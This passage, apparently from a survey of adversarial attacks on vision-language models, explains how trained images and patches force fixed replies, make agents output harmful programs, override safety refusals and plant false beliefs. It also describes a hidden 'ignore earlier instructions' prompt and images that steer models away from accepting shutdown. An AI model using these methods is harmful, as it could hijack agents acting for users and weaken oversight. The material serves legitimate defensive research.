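A model forced to give a constant reply can ignore the user's text. The perturbation mainly has to produce the first few words, because a language model that has written half of the target sentence is likely to finish it. To copy the user's text into a command, the model has to write the fixed opening, reproduce an instruction that it would normally obey, and then close the command correctly. Bailey and colleagues likewise attribute the lower success rates for copying to having to get every character of the template right and also fill it with the right text.

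A larger budget doesn't always raise the copying rate, which was 80% at 4/255 and 73% at 8/255, even though every picture allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. With 1,000 test instructions, a seven-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of instructions. Each rate appears to come from a single trained picture, so it is more likely that one training run went better than the other. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table could have the same cause.

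### When more freedom makes the attack worse

For the safety override, the success rate fell from about 90% with a limited perturbation to 64% with no limit. This drop has a different cause. The training targets contained only the opening of a compliant reply, and the image overfit to them late in training. The model agreed to the request, repeated it and stopped without giving the content. The training loss was low, but Bailey and colleagues rightly counted such replies as failures.

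A tight budget keeps the image from fitting the opening so exactly, and the model then tends to continue as it normally would after agreeing. The other two targets don't have this problem because their training text is the full output the attacker wants. A larger budget helps the attacker only to the extent that the training outputs correctly describe the behaviour the attacker wants.

### The comparison with trained text

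Bailey and colleagues compared the pictures with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, then the leading automatic method for finding adversarial text. It searches for a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a reader, to add to the end of every prompt. They ran it on the same training and test prompts, without the picture.

The text suffix scored 82% on the safety override, but only 13.5% on the constant reply and 0% on copying. The constant-reply score was low largely because Bailey and colleagues required an exact match, and most replies included the target sentence followed by some wrong tokens. The suffix would have scored far higher under Schlarmann and Hein's rule, which only requires the output to contain the target. On copying, the model often produced pieces of the command, such as its name, but didn't fill in the message correctly.

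The suffix had 32 tokens, which Bailey and colleagues gave as the number of vectors LLaVA makes from one picture. An encoder that divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 14-pixel patches would normally produce 256 vectors, so the text attack may have controlled fewer vectors than the image attack. The result supports the view that pixels are easier to optimise than words, but the comparison covers only one text method at one suffix length.

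### Patches in place of faint changes

An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as one image on a web page. Bailey and colleagues therefore also trained square patches whose pixels could take any value, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They tried one version with the patch in a fixed position and another in which its position changed at random in both training and testing.

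| Patch | Share of the picture | Constant reply (%) | Copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, 60 pixels | 7% | 95 | 4 |
| Fixed, 80 pixels | 13% | 100 | 79 |
| Fixed, 100 pixels | 20% | 100 | 92 |
| Moving, 120 pixels | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| Moving, 160 pixels | 51% | 98 | 0 |
| Moving, 200 pixels | 80% | 99 | 36 |

These restrictions hindered copying much more than the constant reply. A fixed patch covering 7% of the picture forced the constant reply on 95% of instructions but achieved copying on only 4%. A moving patch had to cover about half of the picture to force even the constant reply.

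People could also make out words from the target sentence in the moving patches, such as "malware" and "download", along with a downward arrow and something like the Windows logo. The fixed patches and the unlimited whole-picture perturbations had no such features. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch in a known place can exploit details of how the network processes that place, whereas a moving patch has to rely on features that mean the same thing anywhere. Universal perturbations for classifiers similarly contain recognisable features of the target class, which keep some of their effect when shifted. In both cases, a perturbation that has to work under more conditions looks more like its target.

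### Patches on a computer screen

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) applies the fixed patch in a more realistic setting, an attack on a computer-use agent. In such an agent, a VLM operates a computer for the user by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. A separate program, the screen parser, first finds the buttons, icons and text on the screen, draws numbered boxes around them and describes them in words. The VLM receives the marked screenshot, these descriptions and the user's request.

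The patch covered about a seventh of the screen and was either part of the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. No pixel value could change by more than 25/255, and on the desktop the limit shrank towards the corners of the patch, to about 3/255 on average. Aichberger and colleagues trained each patch to make the VLM write one of two short programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. One fills the computer's memory and the other opens an explicit website. Only an exact copy of the program counted as a success.

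The 12 training tasks and 12 held-out tasks came from the same 12 kinds of work, such as setting a timer or changing a browser setting. The desktop and social media settings each had 12 training screens and 12 held-out screens. The desktop screens shared a background, with icons in different places, and the social media screens had the same post at the top, with other posts below it.

Patches trained on a single task and a single screen worked every time on that pair. With new tasks on the same screen, they succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases when the model always chose its most probable token. They never worked on new screens. Patches trained on all 144 combinations of task and screen did much better. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate in per cent, first when the model always chose its most probable token and then when it drew tokens at random from its own probabilities.

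| Setting and target program | Training tasks and screens | New tasks and screens | New tasks, screens and parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory | 100 / 93 | 100 / 89 | 59 / 36 |
| Desktop, website | 100 / 93 | 100 / 90 | 40 / 24 |
| Social media, memory | 100 / 90 | 100 / 75 | 62 / 29 |
| Social media, website | 100 / 92 | 100 / 84 | 98 / 71 |

Sampling tokens at random lowers the success rate even on the training pairs, because every token has to be right. Training stopped when each target token had a probability of at least 99%. If every token were exactly at that threshold, the model would write the 33-token program correctly 72% of the time and the 52-token one 59% of the time. The actual rates on the training pairs were at least 90%, so most tokens must have been well above the threshold.

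For both programs on the desktop, the success rate fell on new screens but not on new tasks. With the new parser and the most probable tokens, the memory program's rate was 78% on training tasks and training screens, 82% on new tasks and 60% on new screens. The website program's rates were 69%, 69% and 42%.

A new task changes only a small part of the input. The VLM received between 3,900 and 6,200 tokens of text, mostly standing instructions and descriptions of the screen, and the user's request was only a sentence or two. A new screen changes many of the descriptions as well as the pixels around the patch, and a new parser changes the boxes and how the descriptions are written. The drop in success is roughly in line with how much of the input has changed. However, even the new screens kept the same patch picture in the same place.

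An agent may also come across the patch only after it has started work. Aichberger and colleagues asked an agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site and put the patches on that page, which the agent reached after one to ten steps. By then its text input included a record of its earlier actions, which the patches had not been trained on. When the agent always chose the most probable token, the memory program succeeded on 100% of training screens and 67% of new ones, and the website program on 61% and 42%.

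Aichberger and colleagues also trained one patch on three models at once. It worked on all three but never on a fourth model from the same family.

An agent can produce the target text without causing the intended harm. *AgentHijack* (2026), a later study of trained patches, separately measures whether the output contains the target string, whether the agent accepts it as an action, and whether the intended effect occurs. Aichberger and colleagues had earlier narrowed this gap by putting a complete program in the target, but their success rates still count matching text.

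### Noise, compression and sturdier encoders

If a faint perturbation depends on exact pixel values, disturbing those values might remove it. Bailey and colleagues tested this on their constant-reply pictures with a small set of Alpaca instructions. They brightened each pixel value by a random amount or compressed the picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. The moving patches withstood heavy noise and heavy compression. Among the whole-picture perturbations, those with larger budgets withstood noise better. None of the pictures had been trained to survive noise or compression, so an attacker who prepared for them could probably do better than this test suggests.

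A more thorough defence is to train the image encoder on perturbed pictures, so that small changes no longer affect its output much. Progress had been slow for classifiers. Bailey and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the best accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 rose only from 66% to 71% between October 2020 and August 2023.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model this way from scratch on billions of captioned pictures, then did the same while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. They tested six target texts, including an email command like the one in Bailey's copying experiment, on ten photographs each. The attack succeeded every time at 4/255 with the ordinary encoder, but never with any of the robust encoders.

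At 16/255, the attack succeeded 3% of the time against Wang and colleagues' most robust model and 65% of the time against FARE, an earlier CLIP encoder made robust by brief extra training. Each perturbation had to work on only one photograph, so in that respect the task was no harder than Behaviour Matching. Some of the perturbations they trained against their own models at 16/255 also contained visible parts of the target text, as the moving patches had.

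Results for FARE vary with the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 steps and succeeded in under 2% of cases at 8/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used 10,000 steps and found that attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded. They had also retrained FARE for larger images and used different target captions, so the number of steps may not be the only reason for the difference.

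Malik and colleagues found that their models, which also used an encoder trained on perturbed pictures at large scale, suppressed the targeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255. That encoder was essential. When they trained the rest of LLaVA on perturbed pictures but kept the ordinary encoder, the model became worse at describing normal pictures and gained no protection against strong attacks.

Replacing the encoder requires retraining the model, so other researchers clean the picture before it reaches the model. In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add random noise in small steps until the encoder's output almost stops changing. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation too.

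In the captioning tests, scores measured how similar the model's descriptions were to captions written by people. On COCO photographs with perturbations of 4/255, LLaVA scored 3 without a defence and 77 with a trained form of JPEG compression. With the new method it scored 117, about the same as on unaltered photographs. The cleaning also removes detail that users need. On unaltered pictures, it reduced LLaVA's accuracy on questions about written text from 37% to 28%.

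Fu and colleagues also tested attacks that aim for a chosen caption on another model, MiniGPT-4. Its replies to unrelated pictures scored 0.42 for similarity to the target. The attacks raised the score to 0.73 and 0.76, and cleaning lowered it to 0.47 and 0.44. But these perturbations weren't trained to survive the cleaning.

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence during training. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the loss over many noisy copies of the picture. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise still protected an ordinary LLaVA against attackers who did this, raising its performance from near-total failure to about the level of the robust models. They acknowledge that noise doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the defence fully. Their noise tests measured damage to captions and answers,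 not whether the attacker could force a particular text.

Fu and colleagues also used untargeted attacks when they tested cleaning. Their attacker knew about the cleaning, averaged over its randomness and used an approximate gradient in place of the true one. At 8/255, LLaVA's caption score fell only from 122 to 115. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers have broken this kind of cleaning on image classifiers by following the gradient through the whole denoising process. It also reports that nobody has yet published an adaptive attack on CoDefend, a comparable defence for models that take both pictures and text. Given the record on classifiers, the lack of a published attack is more likely to mean that CoDefend is untested than that it is secure.

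For agents, Aichberger and colleagues propose a second program that would receive only the user's request and the agent's next action, and would block actions that don't fit the request. A patch on the screen couldn't influence this program directly, but the researchers did not test the idea.

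## Making a model believe a false statement with a generic set of instructions

To force a fixed reply, an attacker writes the reply once and pairs it with every training prompt. A false belief is harder to turn into examples. Suppose a model is to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. It should name Rome when asked where the tower is, list Roman sights when asked what is nearby, and answer questions about fractions or French grammar as before. Covering all this by hand would take a large set of consistent answers. But the belief itself fits in one sentence, and a language model given that sentence will usually answer as though it were true. Bailey and colleagues' method, Prompt Matching, therefore gives the model the false sentence and has it produce the training targets, so nobody has to write the answers.

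### Imitating a hidden prompt

Call the hidden text $h$. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, $h$ told the model to ignore earlier instructions and remember that the tower is now in Rome, next to the Colosseum, and it insisted that this was a fact. The target behaviour is whatever the model does when $h$ comes before the user's prompt $c$:

$$B_h(c) = M(x_0,\; h + c)$$

Here $x_0$ is some fixed picture. Training then works as follows.

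1. Take an instruction from a general collection, put the hidden text in front of it and let the model answer.
2. At each token of the answer, record the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token.
3. Remove the hidden text, replace $x_0$ with the picture under training, and run the model on the same instruction and the same answer, using teacher forcing.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones at each position, using cross-entropy, and adjust the pixels to bring them closer.

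After many rounds, the picture should have roughly the same effect on the model's answers as the hidden text. To make the model believe a different false statement, the attacker changes $h$ and repeats the procedure with the same instructions.

### Why not copy the prompt's vectors?

A more direct method would be to ignore the answers and train the image until its vectors equal those of the hidden text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had considered this and gave three reasons why it is difficult.

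The main obstacle to making a picture's vectors match those of a text instruction is the modality gap. The part that converts words into vectors and the picture encoder come from different models, and nobody trained them to produce similar representations. As a result, no picture gives vectors close to those of the text. A picture may also give too few vectors to match an instruction. PandaGPT's encoder turns a whole picture or recording into a single vector, the same size as one token's vector in its language model. And if a picture's vectors did match an instruction's, they would no longer describe the picture, so the model couldn't talk to the user about it.

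Bailey and colleagues tried the approach informally on their own models and also failed to bring the vectors close enough to affect the models' behaviour. LLaVA makes many vectors from each picture, so the gap is probably a bigger obstacle there than the shortage of vectors.

Matching the outputs avoids the problem because the picture only has to make the model produce the right probabilities, and many different sets of vectors might do that. Like the vectors of a soft prompt, the picture's vectors need not match any words. Matching outputs takes more computation, because each step runs the whole language model forwards and backwards, while matching vectors needs only the image encoder.

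### What an unrelated question can teach

An invented example with only two possible tokens, "Washington" and "Rome", shows how an instruction can help even if the hidden text barely changes the answer. The question is again what the capital of the United States is. Without the hidden text, the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.98 and "Rome" 0.02. With it, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, because the talk of Rome has made "Rome" slightly more likely everywhere. The model answers "Washington" in both cases.

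Hinton and colleagues give the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit, which in its simplest form is the model's current probability minus the target probability.

| | "Washington" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability, without the hidden text | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Soft target: the probabilities with the hidden text | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hard target: the most probable answer only | 1 | 0 |
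| Gradient with the soft target | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Gradient with the hard target | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Training on the soft target raises the logit for "Rome", as the hidden text did, but training on the hard target lowers it and so moves the picture away from the behaviour the attacker wants.

The useful signal is weak, though. Even a picture that matched the soft target perfectly would lower the loss only from about 0.215 to 0.199. For a question about the tower, the hidden text might raise the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95. The gradient on its logit would then be −0.93, about 30 times as large as for an unrelated question. An attacker who relies on unrelated questions needs many of them, and their small changes have to point in a consistent direction.

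Questions that the model answers with near certainty help least. Hinton and colleagues observed that much of what a confident network has learned lies in the ratios between tiny probabilities, such as one in a million and one in a billion, but these probabilities hardly affect the cross-entropy. They therefore divided all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This evens out the probabilities during training, so unlikely answers count for more. Prompt Matching uses ordinary cross-entropy without this step.

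The case against hard targets also depends on how the attacker picks them. Suppose the model with the hidden text draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. "Rome" is then the target in 5% of draws, and the gradient on its logit is −0.98 in those draws and +0.02 in the others. The average is −0.03, the same as with the soft target. But the draws vary so much that it takes about 50 of them for the random error in the average to shrink to the size of the average itself. A soft target gives the exact value in one run. Bailey and colleagues chose soft targets but reported no experiment comparing them with hard targets.

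Whether generic data are enough also depends on the hidden text. An instruction to write cheerfully or with a political slant, like those in Zhang and colleagues' self-interpreting images, changes nearly every answer, so even the plain text of the answers shows the behaviour. A false statement about one building is a harder test because it changes very few answers.

### Earlier ways of imitating a prompted model

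Researchers had already trained language models to imitate their own prompted selves, by changing the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this method under the name context distillation. The prompt $C$ consisted of 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and the loss was

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big)$$

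where $p_0$ is the original model with the prompt, $p_\theta$ is the model under training without it, and $X$ is text from a large general corpus. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It equals the cross-entropy minus a term that training can't change, so it leads to the same gradient as the loss in Prompt Matching.

The method worked well for broad behaviour. Larger models trained this way produced about as little toxic language as models given the prompt. Contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which suggests a small loss. However, only half of the training text was generic pretraining data. The other half was questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where a prompt about a helpful assistant should have a clear effect.

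Later versions of context distillation confirm that stored probabilities aren't essential. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the prompted model samples an answer and the unprompted model trains on the text alone. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) points out that training on sampled text approximates the same objective. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities again but has the unprompted model write the answers, so that it learns from text it would actually produce. Prompt Matching trains the picture only on answers that the prompted model wrote.

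The closest precedent for a trained picture changed only the model's input. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) trained a soft prompt to have the same effect as a fixed passage of text on the next-token probabilities of GPT-2, an early language model. The soft prompt was much shorter than the passage, sometimes just one vector. They drew the training sentences at random from The Pile, a large general collection of text, rather than choosing them to suit the passage.

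The soft prompts nevertheless carried some of the content. One passage was about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel. Wingate and colleagues put the soft prompt in front of a request to repeat the text and measured how probable each word of the passage was. The soft prompt had not been trained with this request. With 64 vectors, the model recovered much of the probability for the names, the bakers and the city. With one vector, most of the content was lost, but "Frank" and "France" were still more probable than with no prompt. In a second test, the passage was about cats and the model had to complete a sentence about a film. It mentioned cats in 60% of completions with the full passage, 69% with a soft prompt of 32 vectors and none without either.

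This is good evidence that generic text alone can transfer the contents of a hidden passage, at least to freely chosen vectors. Pictures may be less suitable, because the image encoder limits which vectors an attacker can produce. Wingate and colleagues also found that themes running through a passage survived compression better than details it mentioned once, and the Eiffel Tower's new location is a detail. But the Eiffel Tower text is only a few sentences long, so a picture has much less information to carry.

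### The tower in Rome

Bailey and colleagues started from a photograph of a village in France and trained it for up to 30,000 steps on the same LLaVA model as in their other experiments. They wrote 20 validation questions and 20 test questions whose answers depend on whether the tower is in Paris or Rome, such as which famous landmarks are around it. They used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to grade the validation answers, and chose the best version of each picture based on those grades. They graded the test answers by hand, counting every answer consistent with the tower being in Rome.

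| Input | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden text itself | 100 |
| Picture, no limit on the perturbation | 85 |
| Picture, 64/255 | 70 |
| Picture, 32/255 | 40 |
| Picture, 16/255 | 10 |
| Picture, 8/255 | 5 |
| Picture, 4/255 or less | 0 |
| Unaltered picture | 0 |

The rates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 questions. Seventeen correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%, and the 5% at 8/255 is a single answer. But the overall trend is clear, and the gap between the picture with unlimited changes and the unaltered one is far too large to be chance.

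Bailey and colleagues write in their abstract that all their attack types succeed over 80% of the time and that the attacks "require only small image perturbations". No image trained for the false belief met both descriptions. The only one that succeeded over 80% of the time had no limit on its perturbation. The success rate was 70% with a limit of 64/255, which lets each brightness value change by a quarter of its full range and is easy to see. The claim about small perturbations fits the constant reply much better, since that attack worked on 99% of new instructions at 8/255.

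Scoring can't explain this difference, because the criterion was looser for the false belief than for the constant reply, which had to be exact. The false belief may need a larger perturbation because the picture has to convey a statement that the model applies to each question, even though it contradicts what the model learned in training. Another reason could be the weak signal from most of the training prompts. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't show which matters more.

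The successful answers went beyond repeating the hidden text. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber, in Rome. The hidden text mentions Rome and the Colosseum but no river, so the model must have combined the false location with its own knowledge of the city. Bailey and colleagues describe this as changing the model's knowledge of where the tower is. A more cautious reading is that the picture had the same kind of effect as the written sentence. The model's weights did not change, the written sentence scored 100% on the same questions, and the false location is gone once the picture is removed. The experiment supports the word "belief" only in the sense that the model answers consistently as if the statement were true.

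The 20 questions also don't show how specific the belief was. All of them had a Roman answer, so a picture that made the model favour Rome in any question about a landmark could have scored well too. Asking which river runs past the Louvre would have tested this. The training discourages such a broad effect, because the picture had to reproduce the prompted model's answers to thousands of general instructions. However, few of those instructions are likely to be about other buildings in Paris.

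In informal tests, the false-belief pictures didn't work on other models.

### How unrelated were the training prompts?

Most of the training data fits Bailey and colleagues' description of it as a generic, off-the-shelf dataset with no relation to the hidden text. That part consists of the 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, which they also used for the constant reply. But they added 3,000 copies each of ten variations on the request "Repeat your previous sentence". These 30,000 requests made up 37% of the 82,000 training prompts.

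With the hidden text in front of such a request, the model can answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. That answer shows the target behaviour directly, and it gives a strong training signal because the model would almost never begin such a sentence without the hidden text. In terms of the invented example, the gradients would be closer to −0.93 than to −0.03. Bailey and colleagues don't reproduce the answers. Some may have been less useful, since the last sentence of the hidden text states only that this is a fact, and a model that took the request literally would repeat just that.

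The requests mention no tower and no city, and they would work equally well with any other hidden text. An attacker therefore doesn't have to collect material on the subject of the lie, so it is fair to call the data generic in this practical sense. But most of what the picture conveyed about Rome probably came from the requests to repeat, rather than from faint differences in answers about other things. If so, the Alpaca prompts served to keep ordinary answers unchanged, so that the model didn't announce the tower's new location whatever the user asked.

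Even Alpaca may have contained a few helpful questions. Its 52,000 instructions cover many subjects, so some could easily concern Paris or famous buildings, and Bailey and colleagues don't mention removing any.

Training one picture on Alpaca alone and comparing it with the published one would have shown how much the added requests contributed. The paper reports no such comparison, even in its appendices, and the instructions that Bailey and colleagues published with their code list only runs for the constant reply and the copying attack. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can plant a false belief without writing any examples of it, but it does not isolate the effect of generic data alone. Wingate and colleagues' soft prompts and the digit network that learned to read 3s without seeing one both make it plausible that generic data would have some effect, but how much of the 85%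 would remain is unknown.

### Imitating a steering vector instead

Researchers can also train an image to imitate the effect of a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's activations (the intermediate results of its computation) to shift its behaviour. To make a steering vector for refusal, they collect prompts with two possible answers each, one that refuses and one that complies. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. Adding it makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes compliance more likely.

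Steering normally requires access to the model's internals each time it runs. Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, trained pictures to have the same effect, so that they needed this access only during training. The objective is

$$\min_x \sum_{c}\sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell \,\big\|\, a_\ell(x, c) - \big(a_\ell(x_0, c) + v_\ell\big) \big\|^2$$

where $a_\ell(x,c)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, $x_0$ is a neutral starting picture, $v_\ell$ is the steering vector and $\lambda_\ell$ sets how much each layer counts. The sum covers selected layers and the last one or few tokens before the two possible answers diverge. The picture thus has to produce the activations that the model would have had with the neutral picture and the steering vector together. As in Prompt Matching, a changed version of the model supplies the target, and the attacker never writes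 out an answer for the picture to force.

The data are very different, though. Phute and Balakrishnan computed each steering vector from examples of the behaviour and its opposite, taken from an existing collection. They used 1,000 training examples for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), 700 for accepting shutdown and 320 for refusal. The prompts for training the pictures came from the same sets. Five to ten were enough for each picture, but the steering vector already contained information from hundreds of examples.

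In *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) tested two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS2, then trained joint pictures to work on both models at once. For each test question, they took the model's probabilities for the two given answers and calculated the share that went to the answer displaying the behaviour. The score is the average share, in per cent. Each pair of numbers below gives the score after steering against the behaviour, then the score after steering towards it.

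| Behaviour and model | No steering | Steering vector | Picture for one model | Joint picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA | 64.3 | 33.4 / 93.4 | 41.7 / 83.1 | 35.3 / 79.9 |
| Refusal, IDEFICS2 | 52.0 | 30.0 / 81.7 | 23.1 / 94.0 | 29.0 / 90.9 |
| Accepting shutdown, LLaVA | 52.3 | 41.0 / 61.2 | 37.2 / 60.2 | 36.5 / 57.5 |
| Accepting shutdown, IDEFICS2 | 45.6 | 31.3 / 62.5 | 34.4 / 67.5 | 37.0 / 63.4 |
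| Sycophancy, LLaVA | 69.1 | 39.4 / 72.6 | 39.3 / 69.8 | 62.3 / 69.8 |
| Sycophancy, IDEFICS2 | 75.5 | 36.7 / 75.6 | 39.4 / 75.6 | 58.1 / 75.5 |

The pictures trained for a single model did about as well as the steering vectors. They moved the score further than the vector in five of the twelve comparisons, less far in six, and equally far in one. Neither method raised sycophancy much, which Phute and Balakrishnan attribute to the models' high starting scores. The joint pictures kept most of the effect, except when trained to reduce sycophancy. For that task, the training hadn't fully converged after 20,000 steps.

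Written instructions did worse in several of these tests. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, told the models to assume that users had valid reasons for asking and to put helpfulness first. Refusal scores rose from 64.3 to 69.8 on LLaVA and from 52.0 to 56.5 on IDEFICS2, so a picture that imitated this prompt perfectly would not have reduced refusal. Bailey and colleagues treat the hidden text's score as the most that Prompt Matching can achieve, but this limit didn't matter in their experiment because the text scored 100%. A steering vector can target effects that a written prompt fails to produce. The vector's score isn't a strict limit for the picture either, as the refusal scores on IDEFICS2 show. The picture matches the target activations only approximately, and the errors can happen to strengthen the behaviour.

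These experiments provide no evidence about faint perturbations, because the budget of 255/255 let the pictures take any pixel values. The score also measures the relative probability of two given answers, which is easier to shift than what the model writes freely. For example, the less likely of the two sycophancy answers could become the more likely one while the model still writes a different reply.

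### Unrelated questions and unseen models

To test whether the pictures damaged other abilities, Phute and Balakrishnan ran both models on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. LLaVA scored 49.1% with a neutral picture and 49.0% to 49.4% with the steering pictures. IDEFICS2 scored 48.5% with a neutral picture and 48.5% to 48.6% with the steering pictures. They found equally small differences with the joint pictures.

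The pictures therefore left the models' factual knowledge intact. But a multiple-choice test is a poor way to detect other side effects. It wouldn't show whether a picture trained to increase refusal also made the model refuse harmless requests, the side effect one would most expect. The stable scores fit the argument for soft targets. If a picture can shift refusal by 20 points or more while barely changing accuracy on unrelated questions, the answers the model chooses on those questions probably reveal little about the behaviour.

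Balakrishnan and Phute also tested the joint pictures on seven models that they didn't train on. They made the pictures with a method designed for such transfer. At each step, it adds noise to the picture and randomly rescales its spatial frequencies, so the result depends less on exact pixel values. They compared pictures trained to reduce each behaviour with a random picture. On four open models, refusal scores fell by 0.7 to 4.8 points and scores for accepting shutdown fell by 1.3 to 5.3. The change in sycophancy ranged from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 2.2. By comparison, the joint picture lowered refusal by 29 and 23 points on the two models used in training.

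The three commercial models don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Balakrishnan and Phute counted how often the behaviour appeared. The largest changes were on GPT-4 Turbo, where acceptance of shutdown fell by 7.6 percentage points and sycophancy by 7.0. The test set had only 50 sycophancy questions, so the fall in sycophancy amounts to three or four answers. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusal and sycophancy didn't change, and acceptance of shutdown fell by 1.6 points. Most of the changes went in the intended direction, which is some evidence of a shared weakness, but Balakrishnan and Phute call the transfer weak. When they steered towards the behaviours instead of away from them, the effect went in the intended direction only on the GPT-4 models.

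## How many training prompts a perturbation needs to work on new ones

Bailey and colleagues used 52,000 instructions to train the picture that forces their constant reply. Luo and colleagues trained pictures to make a model answer "unknown" to everything, using between one and 100 prompts, and measured how the number affected success on other prompts. Because the target reply was always the same, extra prompts added no information about the behaviour and only had to represent what users might type.

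### Training against harder prompts

The experiments compare the researchers' method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), with two baselines. Single-P trains the picture on one prompt, and Multi-P trains it on several by adding up the losses, as in the standard objective. CroPA starts with the same prompts as Multi-P but alters them during training to counteract the picture's effect.

CroPA alters the prompt's vectors, so the altered prompt doesn't have to correspond to any words. The objective is

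$$\min_{\delta_v}\;\max_{\delta_t}\; L\big(M(x+\delta_v,\; c+\delta_t),\; T\big)$$

where $\delta_v$ is the perturbation of the picture $x$, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation of the vectors of prompt $c$, and $T$ is the target text. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a training prompt at random and add its current perturbation to its vectors.
2. Run the model on the picture and these vectors, and update the picture with one step of projected gradient descent to lower the loss on the target text.
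3. Once every few rounds, also move the prompt's vectors one small step in the direction that raises the loss.

At the end, the attacker keeps the picture and discards the prompt perturbations, and the tests use unaltered prompts.

If a training prompt is "Are any boats visible?", Multi-P optimizes the picture for a low loss on that exact question. Once the loss is low, the question contributes little more to the optimization. CroPA keeps shifting the question's vectors to values where the picture works less well, so the picture has to work across a region around the question. A new question is more likely to resemble something in that region than the original question alone.

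Luo and colleagues support this explanation with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot in which the altered prompts cover a wider area than the originals. The plot is weak evidence, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances well. They also found that every altered vector was still closest to its original word, so the shifts can't have been very large.

A test of different step sizes for the prompt perturbation is more convincing. The step size with the highest success rate did not produce the lowest final loss. With that step size, the loss rose slightly after about 500 rounds, while success on test prompts rose sharply. This would be expected if harder prompts kept the picture from fitting the training prompts too closely. A step size ten times as large made the prompts so hard that training failed to converge.

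### Success by task and by number of prompts

The main tests, with a budget of 16/255 and exact-match scoring, used photographs from COCO and a separate perturbation for each. The researchers chose "unknown" because models seldom give that answer anyway. The test prompts were of four kinds: general questions that suit any picture, questions about the particular picture, requests for a one-word label (classification), and requests for a caption. With one training prompt for Single-P and ten for the other methods, the success rates in per cent were:

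| Model and method | General questions | Specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, Single-P | 24 | 39 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| OpenFlamingo, Multi-P | 67 | 86 | 64 | 31 | 62 |
| OpenFlamingo, CroPA | 92 | 98 | 70 | 34 | 74 |
| BLIP-2, Single-P | 24 | 34 | 45 | 32 | 34 |
| BLIP-2, Multi-P | 68 | 81 | 68 | 67 | 71 |
| BLIP-2, CroPA | 86 | 90 | 82 | 84 | 86 |

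CroPA also had the highest average on InstructBLIP. Caption requests were by far the hardest for OpenFlamingo but not for BLIP-2, so the difficulty also depends on the model. Raising the budget to 32/255 helped little, increasing CroPA's captioning rate on OpenFlamingo only to 42% and its average to 75%. At 8/255, the average fell to 45% and captioning to 3%.

The next table shows how the average success rate, in per cent, changed with the number of training prompts. With one prompt, Multi-P is the same as Single-P.

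| Training prompts | OpenFlamingo, Multi-P | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, Multi-P | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

Most of the gain comes from the first five prompts. Beyond ten, Multi-P stops improving and CroPA improves slowly. On both models, CroPA with five prompts does better than Multi-P with 100, so making a few prompts harder helps more than using many ordinary ones.

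The prompts themselves may partly explain the flattening. Many of the general questions differ only in the object they ask about, such as birds, boats or bottles, so adding another one brings little variety. Training length may also contribute. Each round uses one prompt, so in a run of fixed length, a prompt in a set of 100 gets a tenth as many rounds as a prompt in a set of ten. With ten prompts, Multi-P was still improving after 1,000 rounds.

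Other researchers now routinely vary the prompt. *VisInject* (2026), for example, draws one of 60 questions at random for each training step, on the grounds that a picture tuned to "Describe this image" would fail on "What is this?". The Single-P results suggest such a picture would fail often but not always.

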